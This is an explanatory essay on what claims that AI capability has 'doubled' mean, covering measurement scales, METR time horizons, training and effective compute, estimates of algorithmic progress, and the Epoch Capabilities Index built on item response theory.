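# What it means for AI capability to double, and how policy should use the claim

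## What does it mean to say that AI capability has doubled?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do more each year, and since 2025 people have often expressed this growth as a doubling time, which is the time a quantity takes to double if it grows by a constant factor per unit of time. The best-known figure comes from METR, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. In March 2025 METR published a chart showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years), and that the chart helped set off calls for a slowdown in AI development from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio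 and the US senator Bernie Sanders, among others.

Public accounts tend to turn a doubling in task length into a doubling in general capability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) introduced the chart as one about software development, then said AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. It explained only further down that the chart measures the length of a task that an AI can complete half the time. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, go further, concluding from the seven-month doubling that AI systems become over three times more capable each year and will be over 1000 times as capable within six years. They add that nobody yet knows whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

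The arithmetic is right, but "tasks twice as long" does not by itself mean "twice as capable". Task length is a quantity, while capability only becomes one when somebody says how to measure it. "AI capability has doubled" is incomplete in the same way as "the city has doubled", which could mean its population, area or tax revenue, any of which can double without the others.

Claims that AI capability has doubled are nearly always about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The best model changes over time, so a doubling compares the best model of one year with the best model of another. Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierMath, for example, has 300 hard math problems, and a model's score is the share it solves.

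### How to calculate a doubling time

Suppose a quantity has the value x₁ at one date and x₂ a time t later. If it grew by a constant factor per month, then x₂ = x₁ · 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for d gives

d = t · ln 2 / ln(x₂/x₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, makes a convenient check. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public dashboard, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year. With t = 12 months and a ratio of 5, the formula gives 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months, which is the doubling time on the dashboard.

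A quantity with a doubling time of d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. A doubling time of seven months means growth of about 3.3 times a year, and one of 3.6 months means about 10 times. Over two years the factors are about 11 and about 100, so a difference of a few months in d changes extrapolations considerably.

The formula gives a doubling time for any two positive values if the second is larger, even if the growth between them was not exponential. If a quantity measures 10, 20, 30 and 40 in successive years, it grows by 10 units each year, but its calculated doubling time is 12 months over the first year, 21 months over the second and 29 months over the third. A single doubling time describes the growth only if several measurements lie close to a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic axis.

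### Scales on which "twice" has a meaning

The formula also divides x₂ by x₁, but that ratio isn't meaningful for every set of numbers. The standard explanation comes from psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, without agreeing. Stevens (1946) answered in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how the numbers can be changed without losing their usefulness.

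A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, so one may convert its values only by multiplying them all by a constant, as when inches become feet. A plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in feet. An interval scale has equal steps but a zero chosen for convenience, so one may also add a constant. Stevens's examples are Celsius and Fahrenheit. Going from 10°C to 20°C looks like a doubling, but in Fahrenheit it is a change from 50° to 68°. Stevens calls it meaningless to say that one value on such a scale is twice another. He classes calendar dates as an interval scale too, but says that one period of time can properly be double another.

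He also describes ordinal scales, such as the scale of mineral hardness, which show only rank. He classes intelligence tests as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones, and says their users don't need to define what zero intelligence would mean. That is reasonable for ranking people, but a claim that an intelligence has doubled requires a defined zero.

Suppose one model scores 100 and its successor 110 on a scale with an arbitrary zero. The successor looks 10% better. Subtracting 90 from every score only moves the zero, but the models now score 10 and 20, and capability has "doubled". If we subtract 95 instead, it has tripled. Only the 10-point difference between the models stays the same wherever the zero is set.

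The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI rescales the raw estimates so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. It could equally have set these scores at 20 and 40, and GPT-5 would then have had twice the score instead of 15% more. Epoch AI warns in its guide to the index that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves". Consistent with this, its dashboard lists doubling times for training compute and for chips but gives the growth of the index only in points per year.

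Statisticians have never fully accepted Stevens's scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) object that a scale's type depends on the question the numbers are used to answer. They describe a reception where guests received consecutively numbered raffle tickets at the door. When 126 won, one guest compared it with her own ticket, using the number as a label. Then she looked around and remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, using the same number as a count with a true zero.

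A model that solves 120 of the 300 FrontierMath problems has solved twice as many as a model that solves 60, but it doesn't follow that it has twice the mathematical ability. Lizka Vaintrob's essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* explains that a benchmark's designers choose the tasks and their weights, and these choices stretch some ranges of ability and compress others. A jump of 60 problems might reflect a broad advance, or one new skill that unlocks 60 similar problems. Velleman and Wilkinson also point out that percentages fit none of Stevens's types of measurement scale, because they have a limit at both ends. A score of 60% can't double, so no percentage can keep a constant doubling time, whatever happens to AI.

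They object to using scale types to forbid calculations in advance, but they recommend reaching a conclusion first and then asking whether the data can plausibly have the scale that the conclusion requires. "Twice as capable" requires a ratio scale of capability as a whole, and a score with an arbitrary zero or a fixed ceiling doesn't supply one.

### Why a true zero does not settle the matter

By Stevens's test, it is meaningful to say that task length has doubled, because two hours is twice one hour in any unit. But people who agree on every measurement of task length can still disagree about which function of it to call capability, and the doubling time depends on that choice.

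If x doubles every d months, then x to the power p grows as 2^(pt/d), where t is time in months, so it doubles every d/p months. For example, if the edge of a cube doubles every 7 months, the area of a face doubles every 3.5 months and the volume every 2.3 months. All three measures have a true zero and describe the same cube. Similarly, if task length doubles every 7 months, someone who thinks capability is proportional to the square root of task length would conclude from the same data that capability doubles every 14 months.

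If x doubles every d months, its logarithm, log₂ x, rises by 1 every d months, so it follows a straight line and has no constant doubling time. If AI can complete tasks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours at successive dates 7 months apart, the base-2 logarithms of these lengths are 0, 1, 2 and 3. In minutes the lengths are 60, 120, 240 and 480, and their logarithms are 5.9, 6.9, 7.9 and 8.9. Changing the unit adds 5.9 to every logarithm, so the logarithm of a ratio scale is an interval scale. When the task length goes from 2 to 4 hours, the logarithm doubles if length is measured in hours (from 1 to 2) but not if it is measured in minutes (from 6.9 to 7.9).

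When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, which is how long tasks take humans when a model is predicted to complete them with a stated probability. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on one chart and an exponential curve on the other, and both charts can be correct. Whether capability "really" grows exponentially depends on which scale is taken to measure capability. That choice has to be justified by something outside the data, such as what the longer tasks are worth to the people who want them done.

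### What goes into AI, what it can do, and what it changes

Some reported doublings are in what goes into AI, such as training compute, chips and money. Others are in the scores AI gets or the tasks it completes on tests. A third group covers AI's effects on the world, such as how many people use it, what firms earn from it and how many jobs it creates or removes. O'Neill and colleagues put doubling times for technical performance, research and development, and investment in one chart, whose title describes them as growing model capabilities. But if a company spends twice as much to train an equally good model, its spending has doubled and the model's capability has not.

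A doubling time for one measure can be converted into a doubling time for another only if someone has measured how the two are related. For example, if compute doubled every 5.2 months and test results grew with the square root of compute, the results would double every 10.4 months. If they grew with the logarithm of compute instead, they would rise by a constant amount each month and have no fixed doubling time.

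Effects in the world may also arrive late. In February 2026, Coast FM reported that employment statistics in the UK and the US showed little sign of AI's effects, and that advertisements for software engineers on Indeed were rising. Joel Becker of METR replied that economic statistics lag by some months, while much of the progress in software had come only recently. That is a reasonable answer about timing, but it doesn't show that the effects, once they arrive, will grow as fast as task lengths. Vaintrob considers data on use and economic impact slower and harder to collect than benchmark scores, but generally more meaningful.

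### A doubled level and a doubled pace

"Twice" can refer to the level, meaning how capable AI is at a given date, or to the pace, meaning how fast the level rises. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, November 2026) reported a doubling of each kind. It reported that the length of tasks AI can complete, which is a level, had doubled every four months. It also reported that, according to a separate METR study, AI might be accelerating the pace of AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two.

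Anthropic's safety policy uses the second sense. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one of the policy's thresholds as requiring overall capabilities progress to run twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The company could cross that threshold with a model only a little more capable than the last one, and the level of capability could double many times at a steady pace without crossing it.

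When a quantity grows exponentially, doubling its pace normally means halving its doubling time. If the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.5, the yearly growth factor is squared, rising from 3.3 to nearly 11. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, describes this change as "twice as fast in log space". The words "in log space" are needed because the pace measured in hours doubles every time the level does, even if the exponential trend hasn't sped up. For example, if task length grows from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8 over successive doubling periods, the gains are 1, 2 and 4 hours.

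On an interval scale, a claim that the pace of progress has doubled makes sense, but a claim that the level has doubled does not. Moving the zero doesn't change the difference between two scores, and changing the unit multiplies every difference by the same factor, so the ratio of two differences stays the same. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem step by step before answering), compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The ratio, 2.3, would be the same wherever Epoch AI had put the zero. But it depends on points being equal steps in capability along the whole scale, and that equality comes from the index's statistical model.

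Errors in how long people take over the tasks can also affect the estimated level of AI capability more than its pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people changed the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that inflates x₁ and x₂ by the same factor cancels in the formula's ratio x₂/x₁ but remains in the level. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at a doubling time of 7 months, the date on which AI reaches a given task length could be off by more than 8 months. The error doesn't cancel if it grows with the difficulty of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, and asks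 METR for the data to test it.

### Four questions to put to a doubling claim

1. Of what? The answer should be a quantity with a unit, such as operations, hours or dollars, and should make plain whether its level or its pace has doubled. It helps to know how directly anyone observed it. Nguyen and Fithian contrast METR's chart with the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which plots a physical measurement, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that a better method can revise.

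2. On which tasks? Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can therefore train models against it. Epoch AI cautions that work whose quality is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. METR's newer tests give some reason for the caution. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

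3. Over which period? Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives three doubling times for the same METR measure: around 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. They correspond to growth of about 6.5, 3.9 and 3.3 times a year. A forecast that quotes one of them has already taken a view on whether the recent past or the longer record is the better guide.

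4. With what error? If a quantity seems to have grown fourfold in a year, its doubling time is 6 months. If the true factor could be anything from 2 to 8, the doubling time could be anything from 12 months to 4. The errors have been widening at the top of the range, where testers struggle to find tasks hard enough for the newest models. Becker told Sky News that METR was "increasingly nervous" about the measurements it published. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 2026, put the problem into the rest of their title: the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

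## How fast does computing power double, and what does that say about capability?

Saying that training compute has doubled avoids most of the problems with saying that capability has doubled. Compute is a count of operations with a true zero, and it has grown by a roughly constant factor each year for more than a decade, so it has a real doubling time. But compute is an input, and only experiments can show how much ability each doubling adds.

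### How researchers estimate training compute

Companies rarely publish the training compute of their best models, so outsiders have to estimate it. If they know the size of a model and how much text it learned from, they can use the rule

C = 6ND

where C is the compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, count compute this way in their own experiments. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

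When a company keeps N and D secret, researchers can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from OpenAI's spending instead, and says that converting dollars into operations took guesswork about which chips the company used, how fully it used them and what it paid.

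The table shows how fast training compute and the factors behind it are growing. Most of the growth rates come from Epoch AI's dashboard as of November 2026, which gives them without error ranges. The two ranges in the table are 90% confidence intervals from Epoch AI's summary of its findings and its analysis of training times.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
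| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 4.6–6.0 months (4–6×) |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months | – |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | – |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | – |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× | 2.1 years | 1.7–2.6 years (1.3–1.5×) |

Compute seems to have grown at a similar rate over a longer period. Epoch AI finds that it has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months, and attributes most of this growth to higher spending. With better chips alone, compute would have taken at least a year and a half to double.

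Some of this growth will be hard to sustain. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of it since 2018, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have also been expanding faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once such companies hold a much larger share of that supply, their growth will depend more on how fast the supply itself grows.

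### Effective compute

Growth factors multiply, so if spending grows by a factor of 3.5 each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance as the year before, compute grows by a factor of about 5.2 a year. This is close to the rate Epoch AI measured.

Researchers treat better training methods the same way. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by a "compute efficiency gain". If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, the gain is 3, and a developer who uses it has in effect three times as much compute. The gain is relative to the methods of some base year.

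Suppose training compute C doubles every d₁ months and the efficiency gain A doubles every d₂ months. Their product grows as 2^(t/d₁) × 2^(t/d₂), so its doubling time d follows from

1/d = 1/d₁ + 1/d₂

With doubling times of 6 and 8 months, 1/d is 7/24, and effective compute doubles about every 3.4 months.

Training compute currently doubles every 5.2 months (d₁), but the doubling time for efficiency (d₂) is very uncertain. An often-quoted estimate is that efficiency grows 3 times a year. Effective compute would then grow 15 times a year and double every 3.1 months. Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At that rate, effective compute would double every 2.1 months, with a range of 1.5 to 3.6 months. This uncertainty matters in practice because some AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to review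 a model's safety, whereas legal thresholds generally count raw training compute.

### Why doubled compute is not doubled capability

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and the usual measure of their error is called the loss. As compute increases, the loss tends to follow a scaling law of the form

L = L∞ + k · C^(−α)

where L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. Doubling compute multiplies the second term, the reducible error, by 2^(−α). With an exponent α of 0.05, that is 0.966, so the reducible error falls by about 3.4%.

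Measured exponents vary with the data and how text is divided into tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 from its own experiments and cites an earlier estimate of 0.154. Doubling compute removes about 6% of the reducible error with the first exponent and 10% with the second. Halving that error would take about 1,700 times as much compute with the first, 90 times with the second, and a million times with an exponent of 0.05.

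A few percent less error may still greatly affect what a model can do. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use the same training methods, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. The researchers compared each model's training compute with its time horizon, though they inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores rather than measuring them directly. On logarithmic axes, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.45, but the line seemed to flatten for the largest models.

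A slope of 0.45 means that doubling compute multiplies the time horizon by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Doubling the time horizon therefore takes about 4.6 times as much compute, or 11 months of growth at the current rate. One doubling of compute reduces error by 3% to 10% on one measure and lengthens the time horizon by about 37%. Neither figure is a doubling or measures how much more useful the model has become.

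### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The efficiency gain A can't be measured directly, but one way to estimate it is to pick a level of capability and track how much less compute developers need to reach it over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* does this for a range of scores on a benchmark index and estimates a weighted average gain of 60× per year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score halves about every two months. But the method depends on a few models at each level, and a single pair can produce absurd results. Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that is a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times.

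Another way to estimate the rate is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this with more than 200 language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and arrived at the figure of about 3 times a year. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64. Ho has since conceded that his method wrongly assumes all developers have equally good software at any given date. If developers with better algorithms and data also train with more compute, it is hard to separate the effect of their software from the effect of their compute. Ho cites an argument by Whitfill that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

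Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, replaced one innovation at a time with an older technique, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The largest reduction came from the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, on which today's language models are built. That reduction grew with scale, from a factor of about 8 at a modest level of performance to 29 at a better one.

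They estimate a total gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 2.1 a year, by extrapolating to the training runs of 2023. They attribute 72% of this gain (on a logarithmic scale) to the Transformer, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed about 20% of total gains to it. The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters.

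If gains grow with scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that keeps training the same modern kind of Transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, doubling every 17 months, although nobody has invented anything new. Its advantage over a standard Transformer stays at a factor of two, so it has no doubling time. The formula for effective compute still works as arithmetic, but its two terms are no longer independent. If compute stops growing, much of the measured progress in algorithms stops too.

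Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. Patel and Han trained small models using a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, doubling it every 18 months. They expect this to understate progress at the frontier, partly because some improvements only help in large models. They also argue that much research on model design served to make very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test of efficiency on small models can't detect.

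The published estimates therefore range from under 2 to 60 times a year, but they measure different things. Ho's best guess of 10 includes training after the initial text-prediction stage, which most of the other estimates capture poorly or not at all. He also admits that 10 times a year looks suspicious, because it would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose algorithms aren't that different. He thinks better data and gains that grow with scale help explain this, but he isn't sure they fully account for it.

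### Dividing the growth in task length

How much of the growth in METR's time horizon comes from compute, and how much from better software? Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, in which case

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of compute + growth of efficiency)

where γ is the slope of about 0.45 from their experiment and each growth rate is a natural logarithm (3 times a year counts as ln 3, or 1.10). They had estimates of everything except the growth of efficiency, so they solved for it and got 1.27 a year, or about 3.5 times. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 times to 37.

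Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses this to calculate software's share of the growth in time horizons. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the share is 1.27 / (1.27 + ln 4.5), or 0.46. The confidence interval gives a range of 0.31 to 0.71, and two other data sources give 0.52 and 0.40. If the time horizon doubles every 7 months, then at a share of 0.46, software alone would have doubled it every 15 months and compute alone every 13.

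I am wary of reading much into the second decimal place, or even the first. The software share is a remainder, so it includes anything that lengthened the time horizon without adding to the compute estimates, such as better data and unrecorded compute.

 The slope γ also comes from only two families of models, and a different slope would change the result.

The share doesn't show what would happen if compute grew more slowly, either. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by 50%, rather than by about 27% (half of compute's share), because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Allowing for the work of human researchers reduces the slowdown only to about 45%. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, they estimate that AI would reach a time horizon of one month in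 2033 rather than 2029. Their model assumes that AI could not do enough of the research itself to make up for scarce compute. Tadepalli studies the possibility that it could. In his simulations, knowing the software share exactly would remove only 1% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could accelerate on fixed compute, while knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45%.

### Capability per parameter and per dollar

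Other doubling times describe how little money or how small a model developers need to provide a given level of ability. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues proposed a "densing law" for capability density, which is the estimated number of parameters a reference model would need to match a model's test results, divided by the number the model actually has. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. They found that density doubled roughly every three months.

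This means that ever smaller models can match a given level of performance, but the best available model may not have improved. The compute needed for training also may not have fallen as quickly as model size, because developers can improve a small model by training it on far more text. They can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

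*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, halving every 3.6 to 5.2 months. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it estimates that better algorithms account for a factor of about 3 each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also found a factor of 3 each year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the match is misleading. The figure from Ho and colleagues is for the compute needed to train a model, while the one from *The Price of Progress* is for the cost of running a model, which distillation can reduce without any advance at the frontier.

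### Reinforcement learning and compute spent on answers

Training compute was a better guide to ability when nearly all of it went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, companies have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from this later training alone. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis that found GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Judging capability by training compute would therefore make GPT-5 look like a step backwards.

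Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute. The same model can do better or worse depending on how long it is allowed to work, so a single figure for training compute may correspond to several levels of ability.

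*METR time horizons now 10x year* concludes that reinforcement learning gave companies about two years' worth of ordinary progress without making compute costs rise any faster, and that capability depends less on compute than people had believed. But reinforcement learning also needs compute, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain its rate of scaling for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their infrastructure. The contribution of each change is also hard to separate, because Epoch AI found that reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and greater use of compute for answers all took off within the same few months.

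More recent evidence suggests that AI's help with research is a further cause. According to Globaia's summary of the METR study of Anthropic, the company's pace of progress had probably doubled, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, though it would not have been surprised if the speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times instead of 2.

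## Can test scores show that capability has doubled?

Whether test scores show that capability has doubled depends on how they are converted. Scores stop at 100%, so anyone who wants to report steady growth has to convert them to another scale first. Test scores still seem like a better basis for a claim about capability than compute, because they measure what a model can do rather than what goes into it.

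### Scores, errors and odds

On a 300-problem test such as FrontierMath, a model whose score doubles from 1% to 2% solves three more problems, while one whose score doubles from 45% to 90% solves 135 more. The first model still fails nearly every problem, but the second has cut its failures by more than four fifths.

One alternative is to track the error rate, the share of problems a model fails. Another is to track the odds, the share it solves divided by the share it fails, so a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1.

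| Change in score | Score | Error rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | × 2 | 99% to 98% (÷ 1.01) | 0.0101 to 0.0204 (× 2.02) |
| 45% to 90% | × 2 | 55% to 10% (÷ 5.5) | 0.82 to 9 (× 11) |
| 90% to 95% | × 1.06 | 10% to 5% (÷ 2) | 9 to 19 (× 2.1) |
| 90% to 99% | × 1.1 | 10% to 1% (÷ 10) | 9 to 99 (× 11) |

Odds have no ceiling, so they can keep a constant doubling time. If a model starts at 50% and its odds double every year, it will score 67%, 80%, 89% and 94% in the following years. This progress is exponential in odds, but it seems to slow down on a chart of scores. Doubling the odds almost doubles the score when it is very low, and almost halves the errors when it is very high.

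Whether to count successes or failures depends on what people use the model for. If a firm pays someone to repair each failure, raising the success rate from 90% to 95% halves the repair bill. For mathematicians running a model on unsolved problems, a rise from 1% to 2% doubles the number solved.

Flaws in the test can distort any of these measures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options, and that mistakes in a benchmark can keep even an excellent model below 100%. On a four-option test, a rise from 25% to 50% therefore means that the share of questions the model can answer without guessing has gone from zero to about a third. If 4% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model will still have a measured error rate of 4%.

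A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the maximum, and Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. After that, even a large improvement barely moves the score. Very hard benchmarks, on the other hand, can't distinguish between weak models. Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. To follow progress for longer than a few years, researchers have to combine several benchmarks.

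### Item response theory

Examiners face the same difficulty when students sit different papers. Their solution is item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer both how able the students are and how hard the questions are from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), which applies the theory to language models, cites a work of 1968 by Lord, Novick and Birnbaum for it. In a common version, the probability P of a correct answer is

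P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the ability of the person or model and b is the difficulty of the question, on the same scale. If they are equal, the bracket is zero and P is 50%. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability along an S-shaped curve. The question's discrimination, a, sets how steep the curve is. With a = 1, a model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering it correctly, and a model two units above has an 88% chance. With a = 2, a model only one unit above has an 88% chance.

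Solving the formula for the bracket gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by e^a. The theory is therefore a way of tracking odds that also allows for how hard and how discriminating each question is.

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model C takes two tests, both with a = 1. It scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one, so the hard test is two units harder. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 73%, which puts it one unit below C. Model B takes only the hard test and also scores 73%, which puts it one unit above C. B is therefore two units more able than A, even though their scores are identical.

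### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this formula to whole benchmarks, with a benchmark's overall score in place of P. Each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope (the a in the formula). The founding paper by Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together came closest to reproducing those scores, without using release dates or training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now draws on 41 benchmarks.

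Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty: WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. When a model's index score goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

Odds don't provide a general doubling time, because these slopes differ between benchmarks. Doubling the odds takes ln 2 / a points, which is 8.7 points on WeirdML and 3.3 on ARC-AGI. If the index rises by 14 points a year, the same models' odds double about every 7 months on WeirdML and every 3 months on ARC-AGI.

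The units of the index are arbitrary, because the formula uses only the product of the slope and the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. The founding paper therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, GPT-5's capability was 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 1.81, a lead of 46%, compared with 15% on today's scale.

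Zero on the original scale was the level at which a model should score 50% on WinoGrande, so it didn't mean an absence of ability either. Without a true zero, the index has no doubling time, and transforming it mathematically can't supply one. For example, raising e to the power of the index gives a positive number that grows exponentially, but how fast it doubles depends on the scale. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the original scale, so the number would double every 15 months. The same gain is about 13 points on today's scale, where the number would double in less than three weeks.

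Researchers can get a meaningful doubling time from the index only by tying it to a quantity that already has one. Ho and colleagues found that METR's time horizon rises by a factor of e^3.69, or about 40, for each unit on their scale. At 0.55 units a year, the time horizon would double about every 4 months. This is a doubling time for the length of tasks, which the index is only used to predict.

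### From 8 points a year to 15

The index is an interval scale, so its rate of increase can double but its level can't. Epoch AI tested for a change in that rate using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had the highest score of any model when they were released and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet. The best fit put that point at 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

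These estimates are imprecise because they rest on 17 data points. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could lie anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines did better than one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. Epoch AI didn't test a smoothly accelerating curve in this analysis, but did in its later comparison of growth curves. Its more recent figures of 6 and 14 points a year come from grouping models by whether they use reasoning, instead of by date.

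Epoch AI wrote in its newsletter that the improvement of frontier models had "nearly doubled in pace". This is accurate, since a year of progress now adds about 15 points, up from about 8, but it is easily shortened to the unsupported claim that AI has nearly doubled. The score rose from 127 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and no one can say what multiple of capability those 27 points represent.

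In terms of task length, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to roughly 5 points. At that rate, a pace of 8.3 points a year doubles the time horizon every 7.2 months, and 15.5 points a year doubles it every 3.9 months. The doubling time would have nearly halved, which is a large change but not the same as a single doubling of capability in April 2024.

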